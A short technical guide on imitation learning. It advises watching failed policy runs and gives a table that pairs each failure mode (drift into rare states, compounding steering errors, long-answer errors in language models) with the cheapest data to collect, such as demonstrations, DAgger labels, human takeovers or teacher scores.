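Before paying for labels, it helps to watch about 20 failed runs, mark the first bad decision in each, and look up the most similar logged states. If the log contains good actions in those states, better weights or a better model may be enough. If it doesn't, the table suggests what to collect first. If the policy's own runs are added to the log, they need weights or labels, because otherwise the next policy will copy the failures too.

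| What goes wrong | Cheapest data to try first |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in ordinary states that become rarer as the log grows | More demonstrations |
| Mistakes in ordinary states however large the log and the model | The missing input, such as a mirror view or a longer memory |
| The policy succeeds but is slow or unreliable | Its own runs, with success labels and times |
| One specific fault keeps recurring, but not every time | Its own runs from the situation that triggers it, with a strict success label (1,200 runs in the collar test) |
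| The policy drifts into states that are rare in the log | Simulated runs, used to reweight the demonstrations |
| It drifts into states the log lacks, and a program can act as expert | DAgger labels from the program |
| It drifts into states the log lacks, and only people know what to do | Human takeovers, mixed with ordinary demonstrations |
| Small steering errors grow | Demonstrations with noise added to the expert's actions |
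| One mistake ruins the run for good | Varied demonstrations of the decision just before it |
| A language model goes wrong mainly in long answers | Teacher scores on its own text |
| A language model lacks the facts or the method | Teacher text, followed by scores on its own text |
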